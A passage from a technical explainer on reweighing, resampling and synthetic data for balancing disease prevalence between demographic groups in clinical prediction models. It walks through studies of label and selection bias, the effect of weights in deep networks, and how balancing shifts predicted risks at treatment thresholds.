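| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage), after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Most of the difference in blood count testing disappeared after matching, and White patients were less likely than Black patients to get a troponin test. A developer therefore can't assume that doctors undertest the same group for every condition. Labels based on blood cultures might undercount serious infections in Black patients, and labels based on troponin might undercount heart attacks in White patients.

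The remaining differences are also small. White patients received about 8% more blood cultures in relative terms, so unequal testing would probably not be the main reason if one group's records showed twice as many infections. Matching on the urgency score could have hidden some bias if nurses judge urgency differently by race, but the results were similar without it.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues note that weighting for selection bias works best when no unmeasured factor influences both testing and disease, which is hard to guarantee. Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives but discards most of the data, and the resulting model may not apply to untested patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes estimating untested patients' outcomes instead of discarding their data or assuming they are healthy.

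### When early cases never reach the records

Doctors rarely miss cases at random, because mild and early disease is easier to overlook. Suppose that 10% of each group has a disease and half of the cases are early. A sign on the scan appears in 90% of late cases, 30% of early cases and 10% of healthy people. In group A, doctors refer only the late cases, so the data include none of that group's early cases.

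Weighting can bring group A's recorded prevalence to exactly 10%, but all the recorded cases it weights are late ones. The model will learn that nearly all ill people in group A have the sign. It will give people without the sign a risk of 1.2%, when their true risk is 4.7%, and most of the ill people whose risk it underestimates have early disease. No weights based on group and outcome can fix this, because the data contain no early cases from group A to weight.

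Jones and colleagues give an ultrasound example with the same flaw, and they doubt that anything short of better data can correct this flaw in general. A model might be able to learn from group B what early disease looks like, but only if early disease looks the same in group A and the model does not treat the groups separately.

In kidney disease, the stage of the disease can strongly affect who gets a diagnosis. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used data from 123,460 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of the 3,524 people diagnosed within five years, the researchers classified 79% as having late-stage disease at diagnosis. They estimate that people with early disease had about a 2.5% chance of a relevant urine test in any six months, whereas 58% of people with late disease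 were tested. Early disease took about four years to progress, so most patients passed through that stage undiagnosed.

Testing also varied between groups. Women's odds of being tested were 0.69 times men's, after accounting for factors such as age and other illnesses. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of being tested of people without it, because doctors monitor their kidneys.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used test histories and the stage at diagnosis to estimate how many cases doctors had missed. They then estimated which patients would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a closely monitored group, and trained a new model on these corrected outcomes. Among people without diabetes, the original model predicted too few cases, with 1.55 corrected cases for every one it predicted. For the new model, the ratio was 1.01. Leaving out sex, ethnicity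 and deprivation but not correcting the outcomes left the ratio at 1.55.

This result is weaker than it looks because the method that corrected the training data also produced the outcomes used to check the model. Simulations are a fairer test because the true outcomes are known, and in them the correction reduced the ratio for the underdiagnosed group from 1.34 to 1.01. The method assumes that tests never miss a case, and when the simulated tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, the correction only brought the ratio to 1.20. The study still shows that a repair needs more than the usual predictors and outcomes, as the researchers note. Here, test histories and disease stages supplied the missing information.

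### Postpartum depression, where the direction of the gap is in dispute

Studies of postpartum depression differ on which groups have higher rates, largely because they use different labels. *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) examined diagnoses at an urban US hospital. The recorded rate among non-White patients was 48% of the rate among White patients in 2019 and 64% in 2020. In a wider research network the rates were almost identical, although race was unknown for a quarter of its patients. The researchers suspect that the hospital's figures reflect who received treatment rather than who was ill.

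*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used the results of screening questionnaires from 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital. The hospital routinely screens patients after a live birth, so the labels depend much less on who seeks help. The gap ran in the opposite direction, with patients from racial and ethnic minorities having 1.47 times the odds of a positive result on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other, compared with non-Hispanic White patients.

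Questionnaires also mismeasure depression. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses, which would mean that screening understates the gap. But *Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors*, a study of mothers in home-visiting programmes, corrected for questionnaire errors and mostly found more major depression among White mothers than Black mothers.

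Balancing would raise non-White patients' scores if the labels were the hospital diagnoses, but it lowers minority patients' scores when the labels are the Los Angeles questionnaires, as Wong and colleagues found when they tried reweighing. Reweighing moved the models' false negative rate for minority patients from 18.4 percentage points below the rate for White patients to 1.8 points above it. Although this made the two rates nearly equal, the researchers warn that it could perpetuate bias against groups whose depression doctors already overlook.

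Liu and colleagues tried to allow for missed diagnoses by computing their weights from a published rate of one in seven instead of the hospital's own. At the threshold they favoured, the share of recorded cases that the model identified in the 2019 data fell from 95% to 71%. They chose instead to remove race from the inputs and retrain, which kept the share at 94%. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, however, describes a study of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in which reweighing reduced the bias between Black and White patients more than removing race did.

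The fall to 71% does not show whether reweighing helped patients whose depression went unrecorded. If the model had correctly flagged a woman whose depression doctors had missed, the evaluation would have counted her as a false alarm. Choosing a remedy requires better evidence about who is ill, such as clinical interviews with a random sample of patients from each group.

### When the label records a past decision

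Even when the decisions were discriminatory, balancing prevalence only partly repairs the data. In Kamiran and Calders's hiring example, 80% of men and 40% of women get the job. Suppose that 80% of each sex were suitable and the employer rejected half of the suitable women at random. A woman with a 95% chance of being suitable would then have had a 47.5% chance of getting the job.

If a model's inputs reveal the applicants' sex, reweighing each sex to the overall success rate of 60% raises a qualified woman's score from 47.5% to 67% and lowers an equally qualified man's from 95% to 88%. The gap narrows from 47.5 points to 21 but doesn't close, because suitable women whom the employer rejected are still labelled unsuitable.

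Lending records can have the same flaw. Ionescu and colleagues note that US lenders have historically approved Black applicants less often than equally qualified White applicants. They argue that a model should depart from those decisions, even though it will look less accurate when judged against them. A lender could instead train the model to predict repayment rather than approval. But nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so this replaces label bias with selection bias.

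A label can also mislead even when it doesn't record anyone's decision to discriminate. A widely used US health algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Black patients had received less care than white patients who were equally ill, so their costs understated their needs. Making high costs equally common in both groups in the training data would have led the algorithm to select more Black patients, but it would still have ranked patients by spending instead of illness.

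Changing the label addresses the problem directly. When researchers predicted future illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients who qualified for help rose significantly, according to *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) also supports changing the label. It measured how hard each group's data are for a model to learn. Among patients labelled high-risk, this difficulty differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was based on cost, but not when it was based on the number of chronic conditions.

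### Adding the missing examples to toxicity data

Sometimes a developer can find the missing records elsewhere. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit trained models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. A model trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people described themselves as gay.

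The researchers took passages that mentioned such identity terms from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. They added enough of these passages to bring the share of toxic text for each term into line with the rest of the data, accounting for comment length. Error rates then differed less between identity terms, and overall performance did not suffer.

Adding encyclopaedia articles balances prevalence by collecting more data, with the groups defined by whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. This is better than weighting in one respect, because it gives the model new examples of harmless uses of a word. But encyclopaedia articles are written in a different style from online arguments, so they are an imperfect substitute for the missing comments.

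In 2019, the Jigsaw team published a large set of real comments labelled with the identities they mention, so researchers no longer had to rely on artificial test sentences. The team also warned that pinned AUC, a measure it had introduced in the 2018 study, can hide bias when the share of toxic comments differs between groups.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues reported that models trained on several popular datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The raters who labelled the training data had often misjudged the dialect. Raters who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Adding more tweets labelled in the same way would have repeated the mistake, so the labels themselves needed correcting.

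### Mislabelling does more harm when a model can infer the group

The damage from false labels also depends on whether a model can tell the groups apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* by randomly changing 25% of one group's positive labels to negative. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all twenty on unaltered labels.

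They also trained separate models to infer the patient's group from the image. The AUROCs varied widely.

| Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.64 | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Skin | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, two datasets | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

Where this score was below 0.9, the false labels did not significantly reduce accuracy for either group. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the group became easier to infer, while accuracy for the other group was mostly unaffected.

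A model's prediction averages the patterns in each group, weighted by the patient's probability of belonging to it. If the image reveals the group, the model can learn that people in the mislabelled group have 25% less risk. Someone in that group with a true risk of 60% then scores 45% and is classified as negative at a 50% threshold. If the groups are equal in size and the model cannot tell them apart, it lowers scores in both by 12.5%. The same person then scores 52.5% and is still classified as positive.

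This also limits the remedy of dividing scores by the detection rate. In the earlier example, where doctors missed 40% of group A's cases and none of group B's, a model that could not distinguish the groups would learn an average detection rate of 80%. It would score someone with a 90% risk at 72%, and if that person were in group A, dividing the score by 0.6 would give 120%.

In the experiment, all the combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all those below were images of skin or eyes, so some other difference between the datasets could explain part of the pattern. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in tables of personal data. They changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and measured how far its true positive rate fell behind the other group's. For comparison, they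 also removed the group from the training data.

| Outcome and attribute | AUROC for inferring the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed | Gap with the group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Good credit risk, age | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 | 9 | 5 |
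| Disease on chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 | 48 | 6 |

Ceccon and colleagues found that, for income, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as leaving all women out of the training data. Removing the inputs most closely related to sex weakened the effect of the false labels. A developer with doubtful labels may therefore gain little from collecting more records from the affected group unless the new labels are better.

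Mislabelling can also harm groups that a model cannot distinguish. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They divided the images randomly into three groups. In one group, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients with moderately dense tissue. They then chose a threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of the non-dense images in a separate validation set.

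In every group, the model still found about 91% of dense images when the validation labels were correct, but only about 83% when those labels contained the same errors. The mislabelled dense images had counted as false alarms, which raised the threshold. Comparing the groups would not have revealed the problem, because the model did equally badly on all three.

The effect was much larger when the mislabelled images came from the scanner manufacturer that supplied 89% of the data. The model found 90% of that manufacturer's dense images with a threshold chosen using correct labels, but only 52% with one chosen using the faulty labels. A small set of carefully checked labels can therefore be better for choosing the threshold than a large set with the same errors as the training data.

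## Computing the weights or drawing a balanced sample

Reweighing gives every training record the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome),

where each P is a share of the training records. For a case, this simplifies to the pooled prevalence divided by the prevalence in the person's own group. For a non-case, it is the pooled share without the outcome divided by the group's share without it.

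Suppose a training set of 10,000 people includes 2,000 from group A, of whom 400 are cases, and 8,000 from group B, of whom 800 are cases. Prevalence is 20% in A, 10% in B and 12% overall.

| | Records | Records if group and outcome were independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cases | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| A, non-cases | 1,600 | 1,760 | 1.10 |
| B, cases | 800 | 960 | 1.20 |
| B, non-cases | 7,200 | 7,040 | 0.978 |

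After weighting, both groups have a prevalence of 12%, and the size of each group and the total number of cases stay the same. Few developers need to write code for this themselves, because *Reweighing* in the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 computes a weight for each combination of group and label and attaches it to the records.

### Choosing the target

The formula always gives each group the pooled prevalence, but a developer can choose a different target. If Q is the target distribution, the weight is Q(outcome | group) / P(outcome | group), multiplied by Q(group) / P(group) if the group sizes should change too.

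| Target | Prevalence in both groups | A, cases / non-cases | B, cases / non-cases | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled prevalence | 12% | 0.60 / 1.10 | 1.20 / 0.978 | 9,890 |
| Outside estimate of 10% for each group | 10% | 0.50 / 1.125 | 1 / 1 | 9,880 |
| Raise B to A's level | 20% | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0.889 | 9,180 |
| Equal numbers in all four cells | 50% | 6.25 / 1.56 | 3.13 / 0.347 | 3,540 |

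Using the pooled prevalence assumes that both groups in the deployment population have a prevalence of 12%. This assumption is rarely justified, because the pooled figure depends on how many records each group happened to supply. If the groups had been the same size, it would have been 15%.

Using an outside estimate of prevalence as the target assumes that the survey or registry it comes from describes the people who will receive the predictions. This target is the easiest to defend when selection has distorted the records, and it can differ between groups. If a good survey finds a prevalence of 15% in A and 10% in B, weights of 0.75 for A's cases and 1.06 for its non-cases correct the data and preserve the real five-point gap.

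Raising B's prevalence to A's level assumes that the true prevalence is 20% in both groups and that B's records understate it. If doctors missed cases in B, weighting will only partly correct the data.

In the equal-cell version, half of each group is ill, which is true of almost no deployment population. A developer might still choose it to make the model perform about equally well in all four cells, but the predicted probabilities will then be far too high for real patients until someone recalibrates them.

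### What unequal weights cost

The last column of the table is (sum of w)² / (sum of w²). It estimates how many equally weighted records would give an average as precise as the weighted one. Reweighing barely lowers this number here, while the equal-cell weights lower it from 10,000 to about 3,540.

For equal-cell weights, the formula simplifies to the square of the number of cells divided by the sum of 1/n over the cells, where n is the number of records in a cell. The smallest cell therefore has the most influence on the effective sample size. Doubling the 7,200 non-cases in group B would raise it only from 3,540 to 3,600, but finding another 400 cases in group A would raise it to 4,900.

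The overall effective sample size can hide a serious loss among the cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where group B had only 20 cases, reweighing leaves an overall effective sample size of 821. Among the 200 cases alone it is 100, because group B's 20 cases carry 40% of the cases' weight. A developer should calculate the effective sample size separately for cases, and for each group.

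### Weighting, copying or deleting records

Schrouff and colleagues treat deleting, repeating or resampling records and weighting the loss as ways to reach the same balanced distribution, but note that the choice of method can affect results. The differences are clearest with the equal-cell target, the most demanding one.

| Procedure | Records used | What happens to A's 400 cases | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
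| Loss weights | All 10,000 | Each counts 6.25 times | The effect can fade in large networks |
| Oversampling to the largest cell | All 10,000, copied to make 28,800 | Each appears 18 times | The model memorises them |
| Undersampling to the smallest cell | 1,600 | Each appears once | Most of the data are lost |
| Balanced mini-batches | All 10,000, over several passes | Each appears about 6 times per 10,000 draws | The model memorises them |
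| Synthetic records | All 10,000 plus 18,800 generated | 6,800 artificial cases join them | The artificial cases are wrong or too alike |

Loss weights multiply each record's contribution to the training error. They use every record and add no randomness, so they are a sensible default for logistic regression and other simple models.

For learning algorithms that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders propose uniform sampling, which draws records at random from each cell, with replacement, until the cell reaches its target size. In the 10,000-person example with the pooled target, a single sample would leave out about 3,700 people by chance. Drawing a new sample for each pass through the data would include most of them over the course of training.

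They also propose preferential sampling, which first trains a model to rank the records, then copies or deletes those closest to the boundary between a positive and a negative prediction. They reason that discrimination most often affects borderline candidates. That is plausible for hiring, but in medicine the method would change how the disease appears in each group's training data. If group A has too many cases, the method deletes those the ranking model scores lowest, so the final model learns from unusually clear-cut cases.

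Undersampling can discard fewer records than the table shows, because balancing prevalence does not require equal cells. Deleting 4,000 of B's non-cases would bring both groups to 20%, leaving 6,000 records and keeping every case. Deleting 222 of A's cases would bring both groups to 10% and leave 9,778 records, but would remove more than half of the cases in A, the smaller group.

With more groups, making the cells equal means discarding much of the data. In *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2023) wanted equal numbers of people from six combinations of age and sex. The smallest group had 27 people, so their dataset shrank from 416 people to 162.

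The study also tested balanced mini-batches. A neural network learns from a small batch of records at a time, so a developer can control the mix in each batch instead of changing the dataset. Neither method removed the differences in image quality between the sexes or age groups, compared with a random training set of the same size. However, the study balanced group sizes rather than an outcome.

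LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared deletion, oversampling and loss weights for class balancing. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on standard benchmarks and tracked accuracy in the worst-performing cell. With either oversampling or loss weights, this accuracy collapsed during long training runs on celebrity photographs and online comments, until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the rarest cell, such as blond men, whose pictures the network trained on repeatedly.

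Deletion worked better on the celebrity photographs but did harm on a set of bird pictures. Most of the land birds were pictured against land and a few against water. Cutting the number of land birds by a factor of 3.3 to match the number of water birds also shrank the already small group of land birds pictured against water.

Balancing prevalence by deleting half of group B's non-cases would also delete about half of any rare type of patient among them, such as healthy people with an unusual scar on the lung.

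As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues suggest deleting some records from the larger class and oversampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This did better than any single method on the bird pictures and the comments. It also made the collapse on the celebrity photographs less severe, although deletion alone still did better there.

Partial deletion can reduce the effective sample size only slightly. In the 10,000-person example, deleting 4,800 of B's 7,200 non-cases before applying equal-cell weights lowers it from 3,540 to 3,340 and reduces the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from 18 to 6.

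### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Weights matter when a model can't fit every training record. In a simple model, they reduce errors on records with high weights but increase errors on records with low weights. A large network can often classify every training record correctly, which removes this tradeoff.

Suppose a network classifies a record correctly by a margin of m on the log-odds scale. If m is large, the usual training loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 6.25 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.8. That is a big change when margins are around 2. But once a network fits all of its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, which increases the margins. When they reach 50, a difference of 1.8 hardly moves the boundary between positive and negative predictions.

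Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They had theoretical reason to expect it. Other researchers had proved that when a linear model is trained on perfectly separable data, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest points on each side, so its position depends on where those points are, not on their weights.

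Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, with weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most of the ratios. Models trained with different weights gave the same label to 82% of test pictures on average, about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

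The effect also disappeared when the researchers gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, because the network could still memorise them all. By contrast, training on fewer pictures of one animal changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate for the imbalance did not correct them.

A penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' influence, because it stops the network from scaling up its outputs indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton point out that the strength of the weighting then depends on a penalty that developers usually choose for other reasons.

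These experiments are less alarming than they first appear, partly because the networks trained for far longer than usual, particularly in a test on pairs of sentences. Developers typically fine-tune the language model used in that test for three or four passes through the data, but its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the most extreme weights. The experiments also weighted classes, not combinations of group and outcome.

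Later work mostly supports the original findings. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) concludes from theory that stopping training early or regularising strongly keeps the weights' effect significant, but notes that this may not improve predictions on new data. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect fades and that dropout doesn't restore it. L2 regularisation restored some of it, but only when the training data were already balanced and the weights were therefore least needed.

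Early stopping also appears to prevent the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw, if the developer tunes the stopping point well. A simple safeguard is to train the same network with and without weights and compare the average predicted risk in each group. If the averages barely differ, the weights probably have no effect.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another solution is to apply the weights only to the last layer, which is small enough for them to affect its predictions. The developer trains the whole network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer with the weights on records not used in the first training. The last layer is essentially a logistic regression on the features the network has learned. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) combines sample weights with this method partly because weighting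 the training of a full network may not change its predictions.

The method works because of the balance of the held-out records. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why earlier studies had seen gains even when these records seemed as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the size of the small cells from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately for the two stages. Accuracy in the worst cell improved significantly only when the held-out records were better balanced than the training data, and it fell when they were less balanced.

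Refitting only the last layer can also repair a network that was poorly balanced in its first training. On the celebrity photographs, training the full network with class weights gave poor results, but refitting its last layer on class-balanced data raised accuracy in the worst cell to that of the best full training run. A developer can therefore try several targets without retraining the whole network.

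But equal cells are not always best. When the network judged whether two sentences contradict each other, its accuracy in the worst cell fell as the cells approached equal size.

With few held-out records, the usual weights can be too weak. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed class weights for the last layer. If 20% of records are cases, the conventional choice is to give each case a weight of 4, the ratio of non-cases to cases. They show that equalising the error rates of the two classes requires a larger weight:

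r + (r − 1) × δ / (2p − δ),

where r is the conventional ratio, p is the share of cases and δ is the number of features divided by the number of records. With one feature for every five records, the weight rises from 4 to 7. With two or more features for every five records, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. Deleting non-cases did worse than weighting in their analysis, because it leaves fewer records for the same number of features.

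The formula assumes bell-shaped data and a squared-error loss. Using it on real photographs also required estimating how many features mattered, and the estimate was only two or three. It predicted the best weight imperfectly, but with 20 held-out photographs it did much better than the conventional ratio for the class with more errors. The formula doesn't apply directly to prevalence balancing, which doesn't aim for equal error rates between cases and non-cases. The result is still some reason to try stronger weights when the held-out set is small.

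### Several groups at once

Balancing prevalence across each characteristic separately can leave large differences between combinations of characteristics. Suppose a disease affects 20% of young women and older men but 4% of young men and older women, and all four groups are the same size. Prevalence is 12% in each sex and in each age band, so reweighting by sex or by age would change nothing. A model that can infer both sex and age could still learn the fivefold difference in prevalence between the groups.

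The reweighing formula handles this if the developer treats every combination as its own group, but that creates many cells. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 groups and, with a binary outcome, 80 cells, many of which will be nearly empty in a typical hospital dataset.

Tiny cells produce extreme weights. If a group of 200 people has two recorded cases and the pooled prevalence in the dataset is 12%, each case gets a weight of 12, so one wrong diagnosis counts as 12. The weight is also very uncertain. Two cases in 200 are compatible with a true prevalence anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which would imply weights from roughly 100 down to 3. If the group had no cases, the formula would divide by zero, and no weights could balance the group.

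The simplest remedy is to merge groups that have similar prevalence for similar reasons, such as neighbouring age bands. Another is to limit the weights and accept a partial correction. Capping them at 5 would raise the weighted prevalence in the group of 200 from 1% to 5.4%, and using the square root of each weight would raise it to 3.6%. A developer can also balance prevalence by sex, age and race separately, adjusting the weights for each in turn until all three are balanced. This avoids tiny cells but misses gaps like the one in the example above.

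### When group labels are missing

A developer who doesn't know people's groups can't compute the weights, but a small labelled sample can help a lot. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling or reweighting classes and groups performed as well as more complicated methods on common benchmarks. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. If a hospital can only afford to label part of its data, it can use some of the labelled records to refit the model's last layer and the rest to compare models.

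Developers without group labels can use the model's own errors instead. One method that Hill and colleagues examine, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out records for which the first model assigned a low probability to the correct answer. The weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is that probability and γ sets the strength, with a further adjustment to balance the classes. With γ = 2, a record with p = 0.1 counts about five times as much as one with p = 0.9. According to Hill and colleagues, the method works because the records it upweights tend to come from the small cells. They expect that retraining with true group labels will usually remain at least as good.

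This approach is risky when the labels are doubtful. If doctors have missed many cases in one group, an accurate model will give those missed cases high scores, and the method will treat the scores as errors and give the false labels more weight. It also gives no control over prevalence in any particular group.

### Generating artificial records

Synthetic data could fill small cells without repeating the same few patients. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the most complete attempts so far, adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce medical images for specified combinations of group and disease.

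| Images | Real data | Groups | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 2,150 images | Light, medium and dark skin | Five skin diseases |
| Chest X-rays | 14,222 images | Women and men | Four conditions and normal |
| Brain MRI | 1,234 slices from 150 people | Under 75, and 75 or over | Dementia and no dementia |

While training the generator, the researchers gave more weight to rare combinations, using either the inverse of each cell's size or the inverse of its square root. An image from a cell of 4 counts 100 times as much as one from a cell of 400 under the first weighting, and 10 times as much under the second. Physicians also compared pairs of generated images and chose the one that better matched a description such as "Age above 75, Demented", and the researchers trained the generator on their choices. They then added artificial images of the rare combinations to the real data and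 trained a classifier on both.

The classifier's results became more equal across groups. These are the gaps on the paper's own scale, where lower is better.

| Gap between groups | Real images only | With ordinary Stable Diffusion images | With FairGen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, demographic parity | 18.22 | 25.04 | 4.51 |
| Skin, equal opportunity | 7.56 | 8.19 | 2.70 |
| Chest X-rays, demographic parity | 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
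| Chest X-rays, equal opportunity | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Brain MRI, demographic parity | 2.68 | 2.87 | 1.66 |
| Brain MRI, equal opportunity | 1.68 | 1.87 | 0.66 |

Adding ordinary synthetic images widened the gaps for skin and brain images. It is also unclear how much balance contributed to FairGen's results, because its classifier training gave extra weight to whichever group had the lowest accuracy. A smaller demographic parity gap is a doubtful benefit if disease prevalence really differs between groups.

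In a blinded review of 20 pairs of real and artificial images for each image type, experts judged that the artificial image showed the signs of disease better in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of chest X-ray pairs and 25% of brain pairs. The artificial brain images evidently lost some signs of dementia. The high figure for skin may also point to a problem, because real disease is often ambiguous, and a generator that produces textbook examples could leave a model less prepared for ordinary patients. Tests on three outside datasets gave mixed results across the fairness measures, and Li and colleagues say the method still needs calibration checks in each group before clinical use.

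*MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial patients to tables of patient records. In a US intensive care database, it generated enough of them to bring each combination of age, race and sex with fewer than 150 people up to 150. A first filter rejected records that looked unlike the real data, and a second rejected whole batches if a simple classifier could tell them from real patients.

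Salarian and colleagues then trained generators on the enlarged data and checked whether each subgroup's share of the output matched its share of the real database. The number of subgroups with about the right share rose from 31 to 44 with one generator and from 22 to 31 with another. But *MedEqualizer* adds patients to groups without controlling how many of them die, so it does not balance prevalence. The researchers have not yet tested whether the added patients improve a predictive model.

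Both methods also depend on the few real examples of rare patients. Two of the three generators in *MedEqualizer* learned each small group only from that group's own records, which covered fewer than 150 people. If those records include only late-stage disease, the artificial patients will probably have late-stage disease too.

### Balance the training data only

The developer should split the data first, then compute the weights from the training portion alone. In cross-validation, this means recomputing them for each split, as Kamiran and Calders did. They left every test set unaltered, because testing has to measure how the model performs at the prevalence expected in use.

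Oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets is a particularly damaging mistake. If a developer makes four copies of each rare case and then randomly sets aside 20% of the records for testing, more than 99% of the test copies will have a duplicate in the training data, so the model can score well on them by memory. The same problem arises if one patient's scans fall on both sides of the split, or if an image generator is trained on test patients' images and its output goes into the training set.

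## What balancing does to predicted probabilities, and how to restore calibration

In the training set of 10,000 people, prevalence is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and reweighing brings both to 12%. A model trained on the weighted records therefore learns the risks of an imaginary population in which 12% of each group is ill. If the difference between the groups is real, the model's scores will be too low for group A and too high for group B.

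### The log-odds shift

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. For a person in group g with features x,

odds of disease given x = odds of disease in group g × P(x | case, g) / P(x | non-case, g).

The odds of disease in the group are p / (1 − p), where p is its prevalence. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these features are among the group's cases than among its non-cases. Reweighing gives all of a group's cases one weight and all of its non-cases another, so it changes the group's odds and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. Moving the group's prevalence from p to q therefore adds

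logit(q) − logit(p)

to the log-odds of everyone in the group, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The shift is −0.61 for group A and +0.20 for group B. The weights give the same values, because the shift is the logarithm of the ratio of the case weight to the non-case weight (0.60 / 1.10 in A and 1.20 / 0.978 in B).

| True risk | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 6% |
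| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 35% | 55% |
| 80% | 69% | 83% |

Two people who each have a 30% risk now score 19% and 34%. A different common target prevalence would change both scores but would not make them equal, because the two shifts in log-odds always differ by 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25, which is the odds ratio between the groups' original prevalences. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that the same formula converts scores calibrated to one common prevalence to any other.

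### What happens at a treatment threshold

Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) explains that a threshold reflects a judgement about the relative harms of unnecessary treatment and missed treatment. Here, the hospital will accept up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

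With the balanced scores, someone in group A reaches the 20% threshold only if their true risk is at least 31%, while someone in group B reaches it at 17%, so the hospital unknowingly applies a different risk threshold to each group.

To see what this costs, suppose the model relies on a test with four possible results, which works equally well in both groups.

| Test result | A, cases / non-cases | True risk in A | B, cases / non-cases | True risk in B | Balanced score in both |
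|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 160 / 80 | 67% | 320 / 360 | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 80 / 160 | 33% | 160 / 720 | 18% | 21% |
| Weak | 60 / 160 | 27% | 120 / 720 | 14% | 17% |
| Negative | 100 / 1,200 | 8% | 200 / 5,400 | 4% | 4% |

Using the true risks, the hospital would treat people in group A with a strong, moderate or weak result, but only those with a strong result in group B. Using the balanced scores, it would treat people with a strong or moderate result in both groups.

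In group A, the hospital stops treating 60 ill people and 160 healthy people. That is 2.7 healthy people for each ill one, and the hospital was willing to treat up to four healthy people to reach one ill person. In group B, it treats 160 more ill people but also 720 more healthy people, or 4.5 for each ill one. Both changes are mistakes by the hospital's own standard, even though it now treats 720 ill people instead of 620.

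### When the formula is exact

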